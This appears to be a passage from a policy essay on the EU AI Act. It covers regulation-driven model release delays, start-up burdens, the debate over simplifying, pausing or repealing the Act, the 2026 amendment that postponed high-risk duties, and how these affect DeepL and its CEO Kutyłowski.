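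Kutyłowski gave another explanation in the same interview with Atomico, saying that people often don't know how to use AI in practice, even though the technology is amazing. He also said that practically every company's board now asks its executives where they are using AI, and that some of DeepL's projects come from this pressure. Customers can be both eager to use AI and nervous about it, but not knowing how to use it would hold them back under any law.

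### Data protection

Customers also can't adopt models that developers don't offer in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Based on public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data.

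GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model release. A year earlier, Meyers had thought that technology companies occasionally held back AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Act, but GovAI didn't study features. Its result is provisional because the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and cover only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

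The delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that this may be partly because regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. If so, companies moved faster once regulators explained the law, even though it wasn't repealed. The same could happen with the AI Act, in which case early delays would be a poor guide to its lasting effect.

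Such delays may slow the adoption of AI in Europe, which worries Kutyłowski, but they also keep some of DeepL's American competitors out of its home market for a while.

### National red tape

In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (2025), Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, and Sten Tamkivi, a venture capitalist and former Skype executive, argue that national bureaucracy holds start-ups back and that critics of the AI Act have picked the wrong target. In Estonia, founders can register a company online in ten minutes for about €200. In Belgium they pay more than €1,000 in notary fees and have to open a bank account in person, and in Greece or Italy the process can take months. A company that expands to another EU country meets new obstacles when it hires people, raises money or serves customers.

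A Belgian founder's notary bill is trivial compared with €200,000 a year, so the fees are the weakest part of their case. The obstacles to expansion are more serious because companies face them again in every new country. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, from the German research centre DFKI, also lists a fragmented market among the limits on European start-ups, along with a chronic shortage of late-stage venture capital and the loss of skilled people to North America and Asia. Meyers agrees that factors other than regulation seem to matter much more for Europe's weak growth.

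But Uuk and Tamkivi defend only part of the Act. They point out that the roughly ten companies building the most capable general-purpose models can easily afford independent safety tests. That is a good answer to Meta or Google, but it doesn't help a recruitment start-up that has to certify a high-risk product, or Kraus's client, who still doesn't know whether the camera is legal.

A start-up can face both kinds of burden at once, from Belgian notaries and from the AI Act. The Act could also add to the fragmentation that Uuk and Tamkivi criticise. Member states are assigning its enforcement to different kinds of authorities, and Meyers warns that a data protection authority and a product safety authority may interpret the same rule very differently. A company that sells the same software in Germany and France could then get different answers to the same question, although the EU passed a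 single law partly to prevent this.

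## Simplify, delay or drop the Act

Some critics of the AI Act want to simplify it, some want to delay it, and a few want to repeal it. Its defenders want to keep the 2024 text. Kutyłowski is plainly a critic, but it is less clear which of these changes he wants.

### The complaints of 2024

European founders were already complaining about regulation in September 2024, when the Act had been in force for less than two months. In DW's *Europe's AI bosses sound warning on soaring compliance costs* (2024), Oleg Stavitsky, who runs the music app Endel, said regulation and bureaucracy were "strangling innovation". Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the industry association DigitalEurope said a company in Europe now spends more on compliance than on research and development. She cited no figures, and her claim would be surprising for AI companies, which usually spend heavily on development.

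None of the Act's duties applied yet, so the founders were talking about other laws or what they expected from the AI Act. Apple had delayed three AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. In an open letter covered in RTÉ's *Tech companies warn over EU AI regulation*, Meta, Spotify, SAP, Ericsson and others asked for quick, consistent decisions under EU data rules, which are also separate from the AI Act.

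Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had just published a report on European competitiveness. Bonefeld-Dahl welcomed it as a warning against loading companies with compliance costs. But Draghi also wanted Europe to invest an extra €800 billion a year, and several founders agreed that money was a problem. Asparuh Koev, who runs the Bulgarian logistics company Transmetrics, said that when he started in 2013, more than a decade before the AI Act, the advice he heard most often was to go to the US.

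Kutyłowski was more cautious than the others. He told DW that AI firms might gain some advantages from being more regulated than their American rivals, but perhaps not enough to make much difference. He said the effect on their ability to innovate and launch products "remains to be seen".

### Keeping the Act

In March 2025 the Commission was considering whether to make more of the Act voluntary. EU lawmakers signed a letter warning that loosening it would be "dangerous and undemocratic", Sifted reported.

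The Parliament and the member states had negotiated the Act for about three years, and most of it did not apply yet. Nobody had experience with the high-risk duties, so anyone who weakened the Act then would have relied on companies' forecasts. This is a good argument for waiting before changing the Act. The word "undemocratic" fits less well, since a parliament can amend the laws it passes. It would fit better if the Commission had softened the Act on its own.

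The danger is mainly to people assessed by AI systems. The European Commission argues that existing laws don't protect them enough, because it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision. A rejected job applicant would struggle to prove discrimination without knowing how the software ranked the candidates.

### Simplifying it

Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, told Sifted that "plenty of small things" in the Act could be improved. But he worried that a revision would take a while and create new uncertainty when companies needed to expand their AI business immediately.

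Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company, said in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) that Mirakl was comfortable with 90% of the Act but couldn't tell where a deployer becomes a provider. A company that substantially modifies an AI system takes over the provider's duties, but Weber said nobody could define a substantial modification. Kutyłowski also complained about how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers.

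The people interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* broadly supported the Act's aims. The study recommends clarifying the rules, closing loopholes and ending double regulation, none of which requires weaker protection. But companies that ask for simplification may also want fewer duties, which is a separate request.

### Delaying it

Two groups of companies asked for a pause in the summer of 2025. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted the first letter after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze. Within days he had close to 30 signatories, including a founder of the coding company Lovable and the chief operating officer of the video company Synthesia, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). The signatories wanted time for "a workable implementation plan". Synthesia's Alexandru Voica warned that without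 a common baseline, each member state would interpret and enforce the rules differently.

More than 45 business leaders from the EU AI Champions Initiative signed the second letter a few days later. The American venture capital firm General Catalyst had brought the coalition together. The signatories included the founders of Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Mirakl, along with large companies such as Mercedes-Benz and Lufthansa. They asked for a two-year pause on the Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that they did not dispute the need for regulation.

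Their case was strongest for high-risk systems. A company that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards can presume that it complies with the Act, but those standards didn't exist. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, according to the European Parliament's research service. Without standards, a start-up has to work out for itself what the law means by, say, adequate accuracy, and may have to redo the work later.

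A pause helps with a badly written rule only if lawmakers use the time to rewrite it. Weber would have had the same problem with the definition of a provider two years later.

### Dropping it

Daniel Khachab founded Choco, which makes ordering software for restaurants and their suppliers. He told Sifted that the Act "has to go" because it stalls the innovation it aims to regulate. He didn't say which of the Act's duties affected Choco. Its ordering software is probably not high-risk, so Choco may have few duties under the Act.

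A better argument for repeal is that laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety already apply to AI. Lawmakers could fill gaps in those laws as they find them, and companies would not have to learn a separate system of risk levels. But repeal would also let member states pass their own AI laws, so a company that now complains about 27 interpretations of one law could have to comply with several different laws.

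Khachab might have accepted less. He said he was optimistic that lawmakers would loosen the Act and hoped only that they would be radical enough.

### Where Kutyłowski stands

In the same Sifted article, Kutyłowski conditionally welcomed the German coalition's plans for the Act. According to a leaked memo, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats wanted to make it more "innovation-friendly". Kutyłowski said such openness would make Europe more competitive in AI, but he didn't name a rule he wanted to change.

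By the autumn Kutyłowski was calling the definition of high-risk systems, and the duties attached to it, incomprehensible and unworkable. Lawmakers could respond by rewriting or abolishing the rules.

On 6 November 2025 Table.Media published an interview with Kutyłowski under the headline "The easiest way would be not to have an AI Act". He may have been saying what would be easiest before recommending something else, so the headline alone doesn't show that he shares Khachab's position. According to the summary, he believes in Europe as a place to develop AI, considers the Act a hindrance and wants Europe to be bolder and improve conditions for companies. These views are compatible with either repeal or a thorough revision.

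The next day DeepL announced Kutyłowski's appointment to the German Chancellor's Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation. He said that people expect AI to raise productivity more than the internet or cloud computing did, and that Germany must "act now as a nation" to benefit. He thought Germany was struggling to put AI into practice on a large scale but could still become a world leader. He didn't mention the AI Act, but this tells us little, because few people would use such an announcement to attack a law.

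The group gives him access to the Chancellor and five ministers. He is the only one of its eight members from science and industry who runs an AI company. His advice to the government about the Act is not public, and Germany can't change an EU law alone.

It is also unclear whether he supported a pause. Sifted doesn't mention him or DeepL among the signatories of either letter, but it names only some of them. If he didn't sign, he may have disagreed or not been asked. His specific complaints are closest to those of the companies that want to simplify the Act, though he sounds less supportive of it than Mirakl.

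### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It is one of ten packages meant to simplify EU law on subjects from farming to defence, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Under the proposal, the start of the high-risk duties depended partly on when the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready. The German AI Association (2026) welcomed the proposal as a "necessary corrective" but objected to this mechanism, because companies can't plan around a decision that the Commission may take at any time. It asked for fixed dates, with an automatic extension if the standards were late.

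Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of talks. The Parliament announced that it had approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The member states approved it on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

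That was six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Andrulis had been right to worry about uncertainty during a revision, because careful companies had to prepare for the old date until the last few weeks, while those that gambled on a delay saved their money.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay much as the companies had. Its recitals attribute a burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and late national authorities.

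| Request | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two-year pause for high-risk systems (EU AI Champions) | 16 months for listed uses, 12 months for regulated products |
| Two-year pause for general-purpose models (EU AI Champions) | No pause |
| Clearer line between provider and deployer (Mirakl) | No change announced in the recitals |
| Fixed dates (German AI Association) | Adopted |
| Automatic extension if standards are late (German AI Association) | Not adopted |
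| No registration of systems that are exempt from the high-risk duties (German AI Association) | Registration remains, but providers submit less information |
| Keep a duty on AI literacy (German AI Association) | Kept in a weaker form |
| Repeal (Khachab) | Rejected |

If a translation company made a tool specifically to translate job applications, the tool would probably be exempt from the high-risk duties, but the company would still have to register it.

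Makers of machinery gained more than software companies did. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to their products, as Siemens and the Dutch chip equipment company ASML had wanted. The Commission will instead write similar requirements into the machinery rules. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count. For medical devices, lawmakers only gave the Commission the power to lift duties that duplicate existing ones. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on how to combine the two sets of rules, so a start-up with diagnostic software still has to wait for them.

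The amendment adds the ban on child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent. It also allows more companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

Some help for small companies will also come later. Member states now have until August 2027 to set up their regulatory sandboxes, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A start-up may then have only four months to test a high-risk product in one before the duties begin.

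### How much it answers his complaints

The amendment does little for Kutyłowski's most specific complaints. Lawmakers clarified the definition of high-risk systems for regulated products but apparently not for listed uses such as hiring, which DeepL's customers are most likely to encounter. They apparently didn't change the division of duties between providers and deployers either.

The German AI Association also warned that large customers can use contracts to pass their compliance duties to small suppliers who have no control over how the customer uses the product. It wanted lawmakers to prevent this. DeepL is in a stronger position than those suppliers because its own terms of use can pass duties to its customers.

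Kutyłowski doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the amendment. Three days after the Parliament's vote, Euronews (2026) published an interview with him from the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, in which he talked about live translation and why people should still learn languages.

The European Consumer Organisation regretted that the Act had been weakened, while the technology lobby CCIA thought lawmakers should have gone further, according to Reuters. In March, industry associations had already complained about overlapping rules in a joint statement, covered in Orgalim's *AI Omnibus is a missed opportunity for administrative clean up* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave Brussels more time.

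The consumer groups have the better case on the delay. A company that would have had to check its recruitment software for bias from August 2026 now has until December 2027. During those 16 months, applicants can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but not on the additional protection the EU had promised them.

### Later dates and hesitant customers

The delay makes no difference to most of DeepL's customers, because they only want translations and never had high-risk duties. A later date may even make them think there is something to fear.

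The delay lets a manufacturer use software that ranks job applicants until December 2027 without meeting the high-risk duties. But a company that signs a three-year contract in early 2027 will use the product mostly under the new rules, so its lawyers will ask about them anyway. Customers of the recruitment company Empion were afraid of breaking the rules later on, and postponing the rules doesn't remove that fear.

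A supplier that puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption suits products that stay the same for years, but AI companies update theirs constantly, and a customer may not know whether the next update will end the exemption.

Fixed dates are still better than the Commission's original mechanism, because a customer can put them in a contract. Whether the dates hold depends on the standards. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies published one on quality management in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. If most are still missing in the autumn of 2027, companies will probably ask for another pause, and those that expect one have a reason not to prepare.

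The delay therefore helps suppliers of high-risk products more than it helps hesitant customers. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines, which exempt translated text, probably helped DeepL more than the delay did.

### Too large for most of the relief

The amendment also extends some of the relief for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown that category. The German AI Association considers this one of the most significant improvements. Previously, a start-up could lose access to simplified procedures after a single round of hiring, long before it had a compliance department.

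DeepL probably doesn't qualify. The EU's definition of a small mid-cap requires fewer than 750 employees and also sets financial limits. DeepL had more than 1,000 employees in November 2025 and later announced that it would cut a quarter of its jobs. If it had exactly 1,000 before the cuts, it would have:

1,000 × 0.75 = 750

That is one employee too many to qualify. DeepL could fall below the limit if more people leave, but it would gain little because much of the relief, such as simpler technical documentation and quality management, is for providers of high-risk systems, and its translator isn't a high-risk system.
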